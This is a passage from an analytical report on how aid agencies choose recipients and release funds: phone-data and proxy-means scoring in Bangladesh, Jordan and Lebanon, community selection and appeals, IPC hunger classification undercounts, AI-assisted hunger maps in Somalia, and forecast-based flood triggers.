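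Changing the standard would also leave some problems unsolved. Pritadrajati (2026), in *Can better poverty prediction lead to better social protection?*, argues that predictive accuracy does not fully account for households missing from the data or for how people respond once they know the criteria. The Bangladesh study could not observe such responses, which might include hiding a fridge from a surveyor, using a phone less, or lobbying the people going to the meeting.

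### Satisfaction and favouritism

In October 2024 the researchers asked 1,100 Bangladeshi households about both programmes. About 58% were satisfied with how recipients were chosen at the meetings, compared with 32% for the phone method, and 79% considered the meetings fair, compared with 45% for the phone method. These large gaps are weak evidence about the methods themselves, because the payments differed greatly in size and came at different times, and the organisers had told people almost nothing about how phone scoring worked. Most people said they had no idea how the programme had chosen recipients. Those who had received the $300 tended to prefer the phone method.

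The Indonesian evidence on satisfaction is stronger because the researchers assigned the methods at random, but it may not apply everywhere. Aiken and colleagues cite an experiment in Niger by Premand and Schnitzer in which people considered the proxy means test more legitimate than community selection.

A committee's leading members may favor themselves and their relatives. Alatas and colleagues tested for this by opening some meetings to everyone and restricting others to local leaders. Both kinds of meeting had the same error rate. Leaders and their relatives were less likely to get on the list through the meetings than under the proxy means test, whatever their consumption.

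However, a benefit of three dollars may be too small to corrupt the selection. *Community Targeting at Scale* (Sumarto, Satriawan and colleagues, 2025) reports a later Indonesian experiment in which a place on the list was worth almost $1,000 over six years. Selection still favoured poor households, to a similar degree whether leaders or the whole community attended the meetings, and residents did not significantly discriminate against people from other districts. The Bangladesh study likewise found no sign that meetings systematically left out ethnic minorities or socially isolated households.

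This is reassuring about facilitated meetings in peaceful villages. It is of little use for judging meetings in a camp or a besieged town where an armed group controls who can speak, so an agency working there would need its own evidence before handing the list to local leaders.

### Enrolling people without meeting them

GiveDirectly ran the $300 programme remotely after the phone model selected the recipients. Staff on a national helpline checked people's identities and helped them open mobile money accounts. In its summary, the charity claims that phone targeting "matched survey-based methods". This is wrong according to the study's figures, and a later passage on the same page contradicts it. The charity's account of the practical problems is more useful.

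The regulator approved the use of phone records for this project only, so a future programme would need new approval. The phone companies took longer than expected to deliver the data, and GiveDirectly now wants formal agreements that give the companies a reason to cooperate. Trust was also a problem. GiveDirectly had deliberately avoided in-person outreach, and found that people came to trust the programme largely through early payments and word of mouth.

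Some people had no phone, and GiveDirectly says ownership is lowest among women, disabled people and the very poorest. In the researchers' sample, only 4% of households lacked a phone, and on average they were no poorer than the rest. Both can be true, because households without phones can include a few destitute families without being poorer on average, and a household counts as having a phone even if only one member owns one.

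According to GiveDirectly's *Five things we've learned using mobile data and AI/ML to identify people* (2025), phone-scoring systems take 6 to 18 months to set up, compared with 4 to 6 months for its usual in-person programmes. Phone scoring is therefore fast only if an agency has built the system before the emergency. In Malawi, the charity enrolled 35% of recipients through phone data and 65% in person, which halved the cost of finding and enrolling each additional person compared with a fully in-person approach.

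GiveDirectly also found it hard to explain the method in a way most people could follow, though a four-paragraph script with pictures and everyday examples helped. People who don't know that their phone use affected the decision can't point out in an appeal that they had borrowed the phone.

### Local knowledge as a check on a score

Aiken and colleagues found little benefit in combining scores with local knowledge. They tried replacing the last households on one method's list with the top choices from another. Adding the top choices from community meetings improved neither the proxy means test list nor the phone list. When they gave the phone model the community rankings as extra data, the share of poor households it found rose only from 32% to 34%.

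In Indonesia's combined method, residents first chose one and a half times as many households as there were places, and government surveyors then applied the proxy means test to those households. This cost more than either method alone and had the same three-point disadvantage as the meetings.

The high-stakes experiment came closer to a human review of a computer's list. Sumarto and colleagues describe how officials showed residents the names that the proxy means test had selected for about three quarters of the places. Residents could add or remove names. The households they chose consumed about 10% more than those chosen by the test alone, so the review made the list slightly worse by the government's standard. But neighbours had independently rated these households as worse off, and residents and village heads were more satisfied. In other villages, where residents could add names but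 not remove them, selection followed poverty less closely.

An agency that targets aid only by consumption would therefore have little reason to let a meeting reorder the ranking from a good, recent survey. It has more reason to ask neighbours for facts the survey could not contain, such as a death last month or a family the surveyors never found. None of these experiments measured the value of such corrections separately. If a village wants widows to have priority, it is fairer to put that openly into the rule for every widow than to leave it to whoever attends one meeting.

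Residents should also be asked only a few questions. The Indonesian meetings took 1.7 hours on average, and the researchers had shuffled the cards, so they could measure the effect of fatigue. Residents judged the first households more accurately than the proxy means test did, but became less accurate as the meeting went on. Asking them about a short list of doubtful cases, such as households close to the cut-off or without a score, would make better use of their attention than asking them to rank the whole village.

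Indonesia used local knowledge to fill gaps during the pandemic. Its national register dated mainly from 2015, so in April 2020 the government asked villages to find people in need whom its existing programmes had missed. By November more than 8 million households had received money under the scheme. Sumarto and colleagues calculate that these households consumed about 13% more than those an up-to-date proxy means test would have chosen, but the government had no such test available and little prospect of going door to door in time.

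## Jordan and Lebanon: ranking families by formula, and what appeals can correct

In Indonesia's pandemic scheme, villages put forward families whom existing programmes had missed. In Jordan and Lebanon, a family that a formula left out usually had to appeal for itself, and many did. The clearest figures come from a food programme in Lebanon, where about half the households that lost aid appealed and at most 3% of those appeals succeeded. An appeal can correct a factual error in a family's file, but most of these families' objections were not about factual errors.

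### How Takaful chooses families

Jordan's government launched Takaful, a monthly cash programme, in May 2019 with World Bank financing. It is a national welfare scheme that excludes Syrian refugees, but it rations cash much as many aid programmes do. Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) describes how it worked up to mid-2023.

The head of a household fills in a questionnaire, usually online. The National Aid Fund, the agency that runs Takaful, takes about 80% of the answers from a registry linked to 37 government agencies, which hold records of vehicles, businesses, pensions and other matters. The Fund first checks that the applicant is a Jordanian citizen who does not work for the state or the military, and that the household falls below the official poverty line. It automatically turns down any family that has a business valued at 3,000 dinars ($4,231) or above, or whose car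 is under five years old.

In the first half of 2022, more than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places, so the Fund also ranks the families that pass, using a version of the proxy means test with 57 weighted indicators. Chronic illness, a female head of household or life in a tent can move a family up the ranking, while an older car, livestock or high electricity use can move it down. The Fund enrols families from the poorest upwards until the places run out, and with so few places, most applicants would have missed out under any formula. Each enrolled family receives 40 to 136 dinars ($56 to $192) a month, and the others get a message that they are "not among the poorest".

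### Figures changed to fit the form

Human Rights Watch conducted 70 interviews between October 2021 and April 2023, 36 of them with people or families who had applied for Takaful. Applicants, and shop workers who helped them apply, said the website's application form rejected anyone whose expenses were higher than their income, but the Fund said it allowed expenses to exceed income by about 20%.

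Abdelhameed, who worked in a coffee shop in Amman, earned 250 dinars a month and had about 460 dinars in rent, bills and other costs. His siblings abroad sometimes covered part of the gap. He could not enter both figures truthfully under either version of the rule, so he reported lower expenses.

Ten applicants said they had understated their expenses or overstated their income so that the form would accept their application. Overstating income was riskier, because the Fund ranks a family by the higher of its declared income and the formula's estimate. Ibrahim, a pseudonym for a man who had lost his job as a pharmacist's assistant, entered 300 dinars to avoid the error message. If the formula had estimated his income at 150 dinars, the Fund would still have used 300 to rank him. An official checking his file would have found nothing suspicious, since Ibrahim had entered the figure himself.

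The Fund set the limit because an audit had found many applicants declaring no income and high expenses. Some may have been lying, but a family living on loans and help from relatives would report the same thing. Asking applicants how they covered the gap might have helped the Fund tell the two groups apart.

Other problems came from what the formula counted. Mariam, who lives in the poor southern village of Burbaita, blamed the family car when her household lost its payments in 2022. They used the car to fetch water and sometimes could not afford diesel. A shopkeeper with almost nothing on his shelves suspected that his business had counted against him. High electricity use also lowers a family's chances of receiving payments, although a poor family in a badly insulated flat may need more electricity than a richer one in a better building.

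The formula also counts only the Jordanian members of a household. Jordanian women generally cannot pass citizenship to a foreign husband or to his children, so the formula counts most of these families as one person. Even if the Fund selects such a family, it pays only the minimum of 40 dinars. A widow in East Amman, whom the investigators call Fatima, has four children by her Egyptian husband. She received payments in 2020, when an emergency version of the programme admitted families like hers. The Fund rejected her three times after the rules narrowed.

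### What the interviews can show about errors

The World Bank replied that Takaful was among the "most redistributive and cost-effective" anti-poverty programmes in Jordan. It was helping the Fund refine the formula and expected to release an evaluation in July 2023. The Fund said that owning an older car never excluded a family by itself and that about a quarter of recipients owned one. It confirmed that foreign relatives did not count, and added that an Islamic charity fund was open to such families. Human Rights Watch answered that this fund reaches few people and usually pays little.

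The Fund would not release the full list of indicators or their weights, which it described as internal and "constantly changing". This weakened both the investigation and the families' position. Mariam may be right about her car, but nobody outside the Fund could check this by calculating her rank with and without it. Two researchers at the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute read the government's technical description and could not work out what kind of algorithm the Fund used.

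Interviews can show that a problem exists, especially when the agency confirms it, as the Fund did for foreign relatives, but they cannot show how often it changes a decision. Nearly everyone who discussed electricity with the investigators used 500 to 600 kilowatt-hours a month, compared with a national median of 300. But these people were not a random sample of poor Jordanians, so high use could still indicate wealth on average while being misleading for them.

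Measuring the exclusion error would require a spending survey of randomly chosen households, including some that never applied. Jordan's government says a World Bank simulation using survey data found that the formula estimated poverty well. Human Rights Watch was still asking for the error rates. It also cites the International Labour Organization's finding that Jordan's social assistance reached less than a third of people officially counted as poor, but that figure reflects both the formula's mistakes and a shortage of money.

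The investigators want Jordan to stop ranking families and pay benefits to all children, older people and people with disabilities, so better measurement would not satisfy them. In an interview for the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice's *Poor Enough for the Algorithm?*, Hiba Zayadin of Human Rights Watch argued that even a technically perfect algorithm does harm if the policy behind it is flawed.

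The consultancy Development Pathways, which favours universal schemes, estimated that a modest package would cost 280 million dinars in its first year, or less than 1% of GDP, rising to just over 2% by 2035. At Takaful's payment rates, supporting 120,000 families costs between 58 and 196 million dinars a year. Jordan would therefore have to spend more or give the poorest families less. Unlike a government, an aid agency with a shrinking budget usually cannot make that choice.

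### Estimating a refugee family's spending from its registration

In Lebanon, the UN refugee agency (UNHCR) and the World Food Programme (WFP) scored every Syrian refugee family in UNHCR's records using a formula that estimated what the family spent, so families did not have to apply. *Targeting humanitarian aid using administrative data* (Altındağ, O'Connell and colleagues, 2020) explains the 2018 version. Three of its seven authors worked for UNHCR.

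The agencies had surveyed the spending of 4,364 households in April and May 2018. The researchers matched these answers to the families' registration records and estimated an equation of this form:

log(monthly spending per person) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is a trait in the record, such as family size, education, disability, district or occupation in Syria, and each b is the weight on that trait. Because the equation estimates the logarithm of spending, the weights work roughly as percentages. A weight of −0.10 on family size, for example, would lower the estimate by about 10% for each extra person. The researchers chose the weights with a method called lasso, which limits the total size of the weights and sets those on weak predictors to zero. This makes the formula less likely to fit patterns found only in the surveyed families.

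The researchers also had to avoid penalising families for the aid they already received. Cash aid raises a family's spending, so the formula could have rated recipients as less poor, and they could have lost their aid. The researchers set any weight on current aid to zero before the agencies used the scores.

A family counted as severely vulnerable if it spent less than $87 per person a month. The formula had an exclusion error of 26.7% and an inclusion error of 30.9%. In July 2018, after the researchers had finished the formula, interviewers visited 521 households to test it on new families. Two interviewers assessed each home without knowing the formula's predictions. Both error rates were between 29% and 30%. The visits also reassured field staff, who had doubted that a formula could assess families nobody had met.

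These much lower rates are not comparable with the 53% exclusion error in Togo, because the Lebanese calculation selected about 55% of refugee families, and even a lottery with that many places would miss only 45% of the poor. If 550 of every 1,000 families were poor, the formula would miss about 147 of them and the lottery about 248.

A short survey of every household would have missed about 134. Altındağ and colleagues estimated that visiting 200,000 households at $25 each would cost $5 million. The same money could pay for more than 2,300 extra families for a year, roughly the number that the cheaper formula missed and the survey would have found. Adding one question about housing type to the registration record would have closed the accuracy gap for every family, whether or not the family ever complained.

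The test applies only to 2018, before Lebanon's economy collapsed. The agencies have since updated the model, but later versions need their own tests.

### Results by text message

In November 2022 a Syrian refugee in the town of Arsal, whom Syria Direct (2022) calls Abu Firas, learned by text message that his family's monthly cash would stop in January because of budget constraints. Budget constraints explained why the programme had to drop people, but not why it had dropped his family. UNHCR's spokesperson told Syria Direct that the agencies could not support everyone in need.

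The CALP Network's *Community Based Targeting Report* found that recipients in Lebanon did not clearly understand the selection and that some believed it contained errors. In *The hidden costs of opaque targeting*, De Soye and Saghir (2026) argue that the formula's opacity feeds misinformation and tension among both Lebanese and Syrians. They wrote for Development Pathways, which has long opposed this kind of targeting, but their complaint is plausible. Altındağ and colleagues published their method and most of the traits they considered, but withheld some sensitive questions, such as those on medical conditions. Lebanon's formula was therefore less secret than Jordan's, although a journal article does little to help a family learn its own score.

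Under the rules in WFP's *Targeting and Access to Assistance*, a Syrian family without monthly aid could ask WFP and UNHCR to reconsider its case once a year. According to UNHCR's *WhatsApp GRM announcement* (2023), families could do this from 30 October to 11 December 2023, online, by phone or with help from staff. The agencies would then analyse the claim and the family's information, but they warned that they might add only a limited number of families.

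UNHCR calls the process an "alternate pathway to inclusion", which makes it sound more like a second application than a review of the first decision. In 2023 the agencies began with 228,300 families. According to WFP, another 15,500 gained aid or a larger package through the grievance process and the expansion of a cash programme. The figure covers both routes, so it is only an upper limit on successful claims.

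The process has since become less generous. In 2025 the agencies moved to three-month aid cycles because funding was uncertain. WFP reports that from April to September they used updated scores from 2024 and made additions for families with protection risks or in conflict areas. Coverage was still high that year. UNHCR counted 182,601 Syrian households receiving cash for basic needs, and 84% of the displaced Syrian households it considered economically vulnerable got help.

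For June to August 2026, the agencies kept a formula but dropped appeals. WFP's *2026 Targeting Cycle* (2026) gives two reasons: the cycle was short, and there were far more vulnerable families than places, so the agencies had used all the money from the start. The first reason is fair, because families learned the results on 18 June and an appeal might have outlasted the aid. The second is weaker, because choosing the right families matters more when places are scarce. The agencies could have held a few places back for corrections, though some families would then have waited longer. Without appeals, a family with a mistake in its file had to wait for a later reassessment.

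### How many appeals succeed

Jordan's Fund received about 100,000 appeals between January and October 2022, a number it attributed to tighter rules. It had 107 employees working on Takaful, which works out to more than 900 appeals each. The Fund reported a response rate of 98%, but a response can repeat the refusal without explaining it. When Fatima appealed online, the Fund confirmed its decision without giving a reason.

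Better figures exist for a WFP programme that gave food parcels to poor Lebanese families, not Syrian refugees. In January 2024 WFP had to cut it from 58,501 households to 25,160. *Targeting Humanitarian Aid in Crisis* (Baliki, Cruz and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation that WFP ran with a research centre, used the cut to test four selection methods by randomly dividing the households among them. Three were formulas that predicted spending, food consumption or a broader measure of food insecurity. The fourth was a points system based on the views of 28 local experts, who favoured familiar signs of hardship such as disability or unemployment.

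A text message told households that their aid would end and that they could appeal. Of the 32,361 that lost their parcels with the standard short notice, 52% (nearly 17,000) appealed. By June 2024 WFP had changed its decision in less than 1% of these appeals, and it later accepted another 2%, for a total of about 500 households at most.

The experts' points system had the highest appeal rate, 56% compared with 50% for the spending formula, although the method was not named in the message. The experts' judgement about hardship also did worse than the statistical formulas at protecting households with few assets. Of the households the points system dropped, 38% were in the poorer half by assets, compared with 30% for the formulas.

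The low success rate does not prove that WFP's selection was right. Reviewers may have found few mistakes, or they may have had no money to act on those they found. Many households appealed because they were struggling, whatever their rank. Half of the households that none of the four methods would have kept still appealed. In the first survey, about 95% of households, including those that kept their parcels, had recently resorted to measures such as selling belongings or cutting spending on health or school. Reviewers had too few places to help most of them.

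### Wrong facts and disputed rules

Takaful has a simple way to correct a wrong fact. If a home visitor finds that a family lives in an apartment rather than the tent it declared, the Fund updates the registry and the formula ranks the family again.

Even this can be difficult. A man in Burbaita said government records still listed a car he had transferred fifteen days earlier. In the same village, a community activist had six or seven cars registered in his name because neighbours hoped this would help them qualify. An official could not tell from the registry whether a transfer was a real sale or a favour. Home visitors can also bring their own ideas of what poverty looks like, so a poor family that keeps its home tidy might do badly. Khaled and Manal, a couple in Amman whom the Fund interviewed by video, said the interviewer asked them to show "something messy".

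For many other complaints, correcting the file would achieve nothing:

| Complaint | Example | What could fix it |
|---|---|---|
| The record is wrong | The registry lists a car the family has sold | Correct the file |
| The formula lacks a relevant fact | A refugee family is deep in debt | Collect the fact for everyone, or let reviewers consider it |
| The weight is unfair | A car used to fetch water lowers the family's rank | Test the weight and change it |
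| The rule leaves people out | A woman's foreign children do not count | Change the rule |
| There are too few places | A poor family ranks just below the cut-off | Find more money or change the priorities |

Debt is a real example of a missing fact. Syrian refugees in Lebanon named debt and the condition of the shelter among the things that made a family vulnerable, according to Airbel Impact Lab's *Community Consultation on Multi-Purpose Cash Assistance Targeting*, but the 2018 formula used neither. When the weights are secret, a family cannot tell which kind of complaint it has. Fatima could have spent months correcting her file without changing the outcome, because the Fund had correctly recorded that her children were foreign.

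Baliki and colleagues calculated what each of the four methods in the WFP experiment would have decided for every household. For 61% of the households, at least one method would have continued the aid and at least one would have ended it, based on the same facts. The choice of formula determined which families lost their food parcels, even though average food security and well-being were much the same whichever method WFP used. An appeals officer checking one file for mistakes would not notice that the decision depended on the formula.

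To challenge a formula, people need its weights, its error rates and a comparison with alternatives. An agency may worry that publishing the weights would encourage families to hide their assets, but people in Burbaita were already putting cars in other people's names because they guessed that car ownership counted against them. A reasonable compromise would be to show each family the facts in its own file and give the weights to independent auditors, who could test whether cars or electricity use indicate wealth. The law may also entitle families to an explanation.

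### The families who never complain

Some Lebanese households lost aid even though the other three methods would have kept them. Agreement among three methods does not prove need, especially as they all used the same census, but these households did suffer more than others when the parcels stopped, as they were less able to make up for the loss by buying food. They were only slightly more likely to appeal (62%) than households that no method would have kept (50%). An agency that waits for appeals will therefore miss many of the families it should have kept, while receiving many appeals from families it cannot help.

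In a 2020 survey of Takaful applicants in Jordan by the Fund and UNICEF, the UN children's agency, 75% did not know they could complain about registration, and 67% had never heard of the helpline. Others gave up, including Misha'al, a father in the town of Dhiban. He travelled about ninety minutes to the Fund's office in Madaba to find out why his payments had stopped, but went home when he found dozens of people ahead of him in the queue. Lack of information cannot be the whole explanation, though, because WFP's message in Lebanon told every household how to appeal.

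Some families had no decision to appeal against. Jordanians who could neither complete the online form nor pay a shop to fill it in were never ranked. Altındağ and colleagues put the number of refugees in Lebanon at more than 1.5 million, with about 976,000 registered with UNHCR. Several hundred thousand people may therefore have had no score.

An agency can look for some of these mistakes without waiting for a complaint. WFP already had the data to score each Lebanese household by all four methods, so it could have sent a reviewer to every household that lost aid under one method but would have kept it under the other three. Baliki and colleagues recommend prioritising households that several methods identify as vulnerable, and WFP has tried this in new programmes in Lebanon. This approach reaches families that don't complain as easily as those that do. It would still miss people the census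 never recorded, and to find them staff would have to visit places and households that are not on any list.

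## Hunger classifications and disaster triggers: when experts decide and when a rule does

The formulas in Togo, Bangladesh, Jordan and Lebanon ranked families within programmes that already had money. Somebody had decided earlier which country or district needed a programme and when it should start. For hunger, panels of analysts usually inform that decision by discussing the evidence and agreeing on how severe the hunger is. For some floods and droughts, agencies instead agree on a rule in advance and release the money when a forecast meets it.

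### How analysts classify hunger

The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) is the scale that most aid agencies and donors use to compare hunger between places. A unit of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization developed it in Somalia in 2004, when agencies and governments were producing rival assessments of the same crises and the confusion was slowing aid. It now operates in more than 30 countries and guides about $6 billion of aid a year. *Inside the black box*, a study of how consistent the classifications are, describes the procedure.

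In each country, a working group of analysts from the government, UN agencies and charities meets several times a year. They review household survey results for one area at a time, often a district. Surveyors ask whether anyone in the household went a whole day and night without eating because there was not enough food. Other questions measure how varied the family's diet is. The analysts can use up to eight measures of food security, though few groups have more than four. They also consider harvests, weather, incomes and existing aid. With a trained facilitator, they follow 12 steps to agree on the share of people in each of five phases: minimal, stressed, crisis, emergency and famine.

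The area as a whole gets the most severe phase that at least 20% of its people have reached or passed. Suppose 50% of people are in phase 1, 20% in phase 2 and 10% in each of phases 3, 4 and 5. The area is in phase 4, because 20% of its people are in phase 4 or 5. An area with 80% of its people in phase 4 and 5% in phase 5 is also labeled phase 4, so a donor who looks only at the label cannot tell the two apart. Phase 3 matters most for funding, because it signals that people need urgent help.

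The measures often conflict. A family that fills up on maize every day may report no hunger while eating almost nothing else, and an interviewer can mistake a religious fast for a lack of food. The IPC's manual explains how to interpret each measure but gives no formula for combining them. Analysts who still disagree can record a minority view or ask for an outside review, though such cases are rare. If the evidence points to famine, a separate group of experts, the Famine Review Committee, checks the findings. The IPC still leaves it to governments and agencies to declare a famine, as The Racket explains.

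### An undercount by consensus

In 2022 the IPC commissioned the first outside study of its accuracy. Erin Lentz, Hope Michelson and two colleagues published the main results in the journal *Nature Food* in 2025. According to the University of Illinois' *Global measures consistently underestimate food insecurity*, they first interviewed staff at about 20 organisations that use the figures, who tended to assume that the IPC overstated hunger. They then examined nearly 10,000 area assessments made in 33 countries between 2017 and 2023, and the survey data the working groups had used.

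In one test, researchers examined the 20% line between phases 2 and 3. Hunger levels have no natural break there, so roughly as many areas should fall just above the line as just below it. Instead, the researchers found areas bunched just below it, in several countries with different overall levels of hunger.

They also estimated from the survey data that 293.1 million people were in phase 3 or worse, whereas the working groups had counted 226.9 million. The difference of 66.2 million people is 23% of the higher figure.

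The groups were most cautious where their data conflicted. Kathy Baylis, one of the researchers, said in UC Santa Barbara's *Global measure underestimates the severity of food insecurity* that the groups seem to fear accusations of exaggeration, "so, when in doubt, they undercount". Suppose four measures put 14%, 18%, 26% and 30% of a district's 100,000 people in phase 3 or worse. At the average, 22%, the district would be in crisis. A group that cautiously settles on 19% counts 3,000 fewer people and keeps the district below the crisis threshold. Adding reviewers would not necessarily help, because a second group with the same fear would probably undercount too.

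Nobody knows the true number of hungry people, because food insecurity cannot be observed directly, as height or weight can. The 66 million is therefore the difference between two interpretations of the same surveys. If the cut-offs for the individual measures class too many people as hungry, the researchers' estimate is too high. The bunching is stronger evidence of excessive caution, because it does not depend on that estimate.

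The IPC does not appear to have published a rebuttal. EDGE Lab (2024), Baylis's research group, reproduced a summary from the IPC's own website that already included the undercount finding. The summary also notes, in the IPC's favour, that its projections were not systematically higher or lower than its later assessments. But working groups produce both the projections and the assessments, so if they are equally cautious each time, the projections will look unbiased even when both are too low.

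Consistency is another problem. *Inside the black box* finds that the vast majority of 1,849 assessments from 15 countries followed the manual, but that the manual allows a wide range of answers for the same data. Groups weighted the measures differently in different places, and some evidence suggests they also changed the weights over time in the same place. Some of this variation may reflect good local knowledge, but a donor comparing two districts cannot tell how much.

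The researchers suggest investigating automated analyses that would support the working groups' discussions without replacing the groups. They also suggest better documentation. In the example above, the analysts might start from the 22% that the surveys imply and have to explain in writing why they chose 19%. The calculation would then be a check on the analysts, the reverse of the usual arrangement.

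### HungerMap and food aid in Somalia

HungerMap Live is a public WFP website that combines IPC classifications with data on climate, markets and farming. WFP launched it in 2020. The April 2026 version adds AI-assisted forecasts for 16 countries with severe hunger, and WFP says Google supported the modelling.

allAfrica's *In Somalia, AI Is Helping Deliver Food to Hungry Families* (2026), a UN News story, describes how WFP uses it in a country where 6 million people face crisis levels of hunger and the agency can reach only one in ten of those in need. WFP credits the map with identifying urgent need in Burhakaba, a district northwest of Mogadishu. The agency then gave food assistance to 48,000 people there and nutrition support to 3,000 women and children. Simon Renk, who heads WFP's analysis and mapping in Somalia, said it had known of the danger before malnutrition could lead to displacement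 or death.

WFP's staff in Somalia use the map when deciding which communities to help first and what kind of aid to send. It does not release food or money by itself, and according to the UN story it cannot replace assessment on the ground. Staff can therefore set the map aside and choose differently. But neither the story nor WFP's announcement names an official who must approve such choices or mentions any record of them. Without a record, it is hard to know how often staff set the map aside, or whether they are right when they do.

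It is also unclear how much the map added in Burhakaba. The IPC's analysts had identified a risk of famine there in *Poor Rains, Rising Prices, Conflict and Flood Risk Drive Alarming Levels* (2026), an update covering April to June. By then more than 37% of young children in the district were acutely malnourished, according to Citizen Digital's *Parts of Somalia face famine risk for first time since 2022*, so the warning came too late for them. By August the rate had fallen to 22.6%, according to Somalia's food security analysis unit (FSNAU, 2026). Aid probably contributed, but a fall in one district does not show how much was due to the map rather than the IPC's warning, the season or help from other agencies.

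Missing data makes a forecast map especially hard to review. According to the World Bank's *Global hunger nears one billion as food security monitoring goes dark*, one in three people in crisis-affected areas were outside official monitoring in 2025. WFP says its own data coverage shrank by 25% in a year. In *What deploying AI in humanitarian response teaches us in practice*, Utkar (2026) describes forecasting projects in which some of the most vulnerable areas had the weakest data and sometimes received risk scores that were too low. Utkar works for Omdena, which was involved in such projects, so this admission goes against the company's interest. Staff should visit districts with little data, whatever risk level the map shows.

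### Bangladesh: releasing money on a flood forecast

In anticipatory action, agencies agree in advance which forecast will trigger aid, what help they will give and where the money will come from. OCHA, the UN's humanitarian office, used this approach in 2020 for monsoon floods on the Jamuna River in Bangladesh. The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund provided the money, and the plan, *Anticipatory Humanitarian Action. Pilot 2020 Monsoon floods in Bangladesh*, covered five highly vulnerable districts.

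The trigger had two stages. Agencies would start preparing if a forecast ten days ahead showed more than a 50% chance that the river's flow would cross 100,000 cubic metres per second at the Bahadurabad gauging station over three days. A flow that high occurs about once in five years. The forecast could come from GloFAS, a European flood model, or from Bangladesh's own flood forecasting centre. The money would go out only if a later forecast by the Bangladeshi centre, about five days before the flood peak, confirmed the danger.

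On 4 July, GloFAS predicted a high probability of severe flooding, and preparations began (Centre for Humanitarian Data, 2020). Within four hours of the forecast meeting the activation trigger, the agencies had authority to spend the money, which WFP described as the fastest allocation in the fund's history. WFP sent 4,500 taka (about $53), enough for two weeks of food, by mobile money to more than 23,000 very poor households. The payments totalled a little over 100 million taka (about $1.2 million).

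A fast trigger still depends on people who can deliver the aid, and other agencies also helped. Centre for Disaster Protection's *Anticipatory action for monsoon flooding in Bangladesh* reports that about 220,000 people received assistance within five days. The final total was 321,715 people, or 82% of the 390,000 planned, according to Anticipation Hub's *Bangladesh Rapid Response*.

The floods were among the most severe in decades and lasted more than a month on average. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2021) found that households that received the cash were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood than similar households that did not. In an article for the Center for Global Development, the evaluators concluded that speed was crucial. However, because the comparison households received no cash, the study is better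 evidence that the cash helped than that it helped more by arriving early.

### The case against deciding each time

About 250,000 people died in Somalia's famine of 2011. Forecasters had been warning of a crisis since the second half of 2010, but donors increased their funding sharply only after the UN declared a famine in July 2011. Each delay in such a case can look reasonable to the people responsible, who may want a better survey or hope for rain, and they don't decide at any single meeting to let the crisis get worse.

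Waiting for an official famine classification takes even longer. Researchers argue in *The Lancet* that mass starvation can go unclassified for long periods because the IPC's famine phase requires two deaths per 10,000 people per day, according to Nutrition Insight's *Experts call for famine mortality measure overhaul*. In a district of 200,000 people, about the size of Burhakaba, that would be 40 deaths a day, so an agency that waits for this evidence will arrive too late for many people.

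A trigger avoids these delays because officials settle the argument before the emergency. The usual reply is that this only moves human judgement into the choice of threshold. That is true of the Bangladesh plan, in which people chose the river, the districts, the flow, the lead time and the probability. The Centre for Humanitarian Data helped them choose by comparing both models' predictions with flood records since 1987 to see how often the models had been right and how often they would have raised a false alarm.

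History could not tell them how many false alarms to accept. Suppose early aid costs C and saves B if the flood comes, but saves nothing if it does not. If the probability of a flood is p, acting early pays on average when

p × B > C, or p > C / B.

WFP claims that every dollar it spends on anticipatory action saves at least seven. If those savings arose only when the disaster happened, acting would save more than it cost whenever the probability of disaster was above one in seven, or about 14%, but the threshold for starting preparations in Bangladesh was 50%.

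There are good reasons for a higher threshold. WFP's figure may already average over false alarms, and a fund that pays out for a flood that never comes has less left for the next one. But in Bangladesh, a false alarm would still have given very poor families two weeks of food money, which is much less wasteful than evacuating a town unnecessarily. Even with a more accurate model, someone would have to decide how bad a wasted payment is compared with a missed flood.

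Making the judgement in advance still has advantages. Officials can test a threshold against decades of past floods, which they cannot do with the decision of a future meeting. They can also consult the people at risk before a flood comes. Anticipation Hub's *Flood 2020*, an evaluation of the trigger, recommended defining a danger level for each flood area with its communities, since the same flow at a distant gauge can pose different dangers to different villages. But a threshold chosen in advance cannot account for circumstances nobody foresaw.

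### When the forecast is wrong

The IPC's experts, not an automatic trigger, raised one recent alarm that did not come true. In September 2026, IPC's *A new risk of Famine arises* (2026) warned that people in displacement camps around the city of Baidoa, Somalia, were at risk of famine in the worst case. Flooding linked to El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, threatened to worsen hunger in the country. In June, *Multiple areas across the south face a risk of Famine* (2026), from the US-funded famine early warning network FEWS NET, had given a similar conditional warning for several southern areas.

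The severe flooding did not happen. IPC's *Millions face high levels of acute food insecurity and malnutrition* (2026) withdrew the famine warning for Baidoa in November and lowered the estimate of people in crisis or worse across Somalia from 5.4 million to 5.3 million. The warning was not necessarily a mistake, because the analysts had described a plausible worst case rather than the most likely outcome. The camps also remained in phase 4, so any aid sent there because of the warning would have reached people in an emergency. But experts can revise a warning on new evidence more easily than an agency can take back cash that a trigger has already released.

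*Food Insecurity Projections for Anticipatory Action* (2026), by the Heidelberg research institute HeiGIT, shows how much a hunger trigger can depend on whose forecast it uses. It compares FEWS NET and IPC data for Somalia from 2017 to 2025. The two systems' assessments of current hunger were nearly identical on average, but FEWS NET projected emergencies more often. A fund that released money whenever a projection reached phase 4 would have paid out considerably more often with FEWS NET than with the IPC.

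Neither FEWS NET nor the IPC was clearly more accurate. FEWS NET's projections agreed with later assessments 61.8% of the time and the IPC's 64.5%. When either system projected severe hunger, it tended to overestimate it. Some of these apparent errors may be successes, because a warning that brings in enough food can prevent the projected hunger.

The choice of forecast became a practical problem when cuts to American aid temporarily shut down FEWS NET. An agency that had to switch to the IPC's data could have kept "phase 4" as its trigger and still ended up with a much stricter rule, so it would need to test the threshold again.

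### When to allow an override

If officials can stop a payment whenever they doubt the forecast, the old delays will return. But forbidding every override would be reckless, because a river gauge can break or fighting can close the only road. A sensible rule would let officials stop a payment only because of a specific fact that the trigger could not take into account and that someone else can check. General doubt about the forecast would not be enough, since the 50% threshold already allows for the chance that it is wrong.

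The Bangladesh design leaves time for such a check. Agencies had about five days between the two stages, when they could prepare the payments and confirm that the forecast data were sound. The payment would go ahead unless someone gave a good reason to stop it by the end of that period. An official who stopped a payment would have to record the reason, so that an auditor could later compare it with what the river did.

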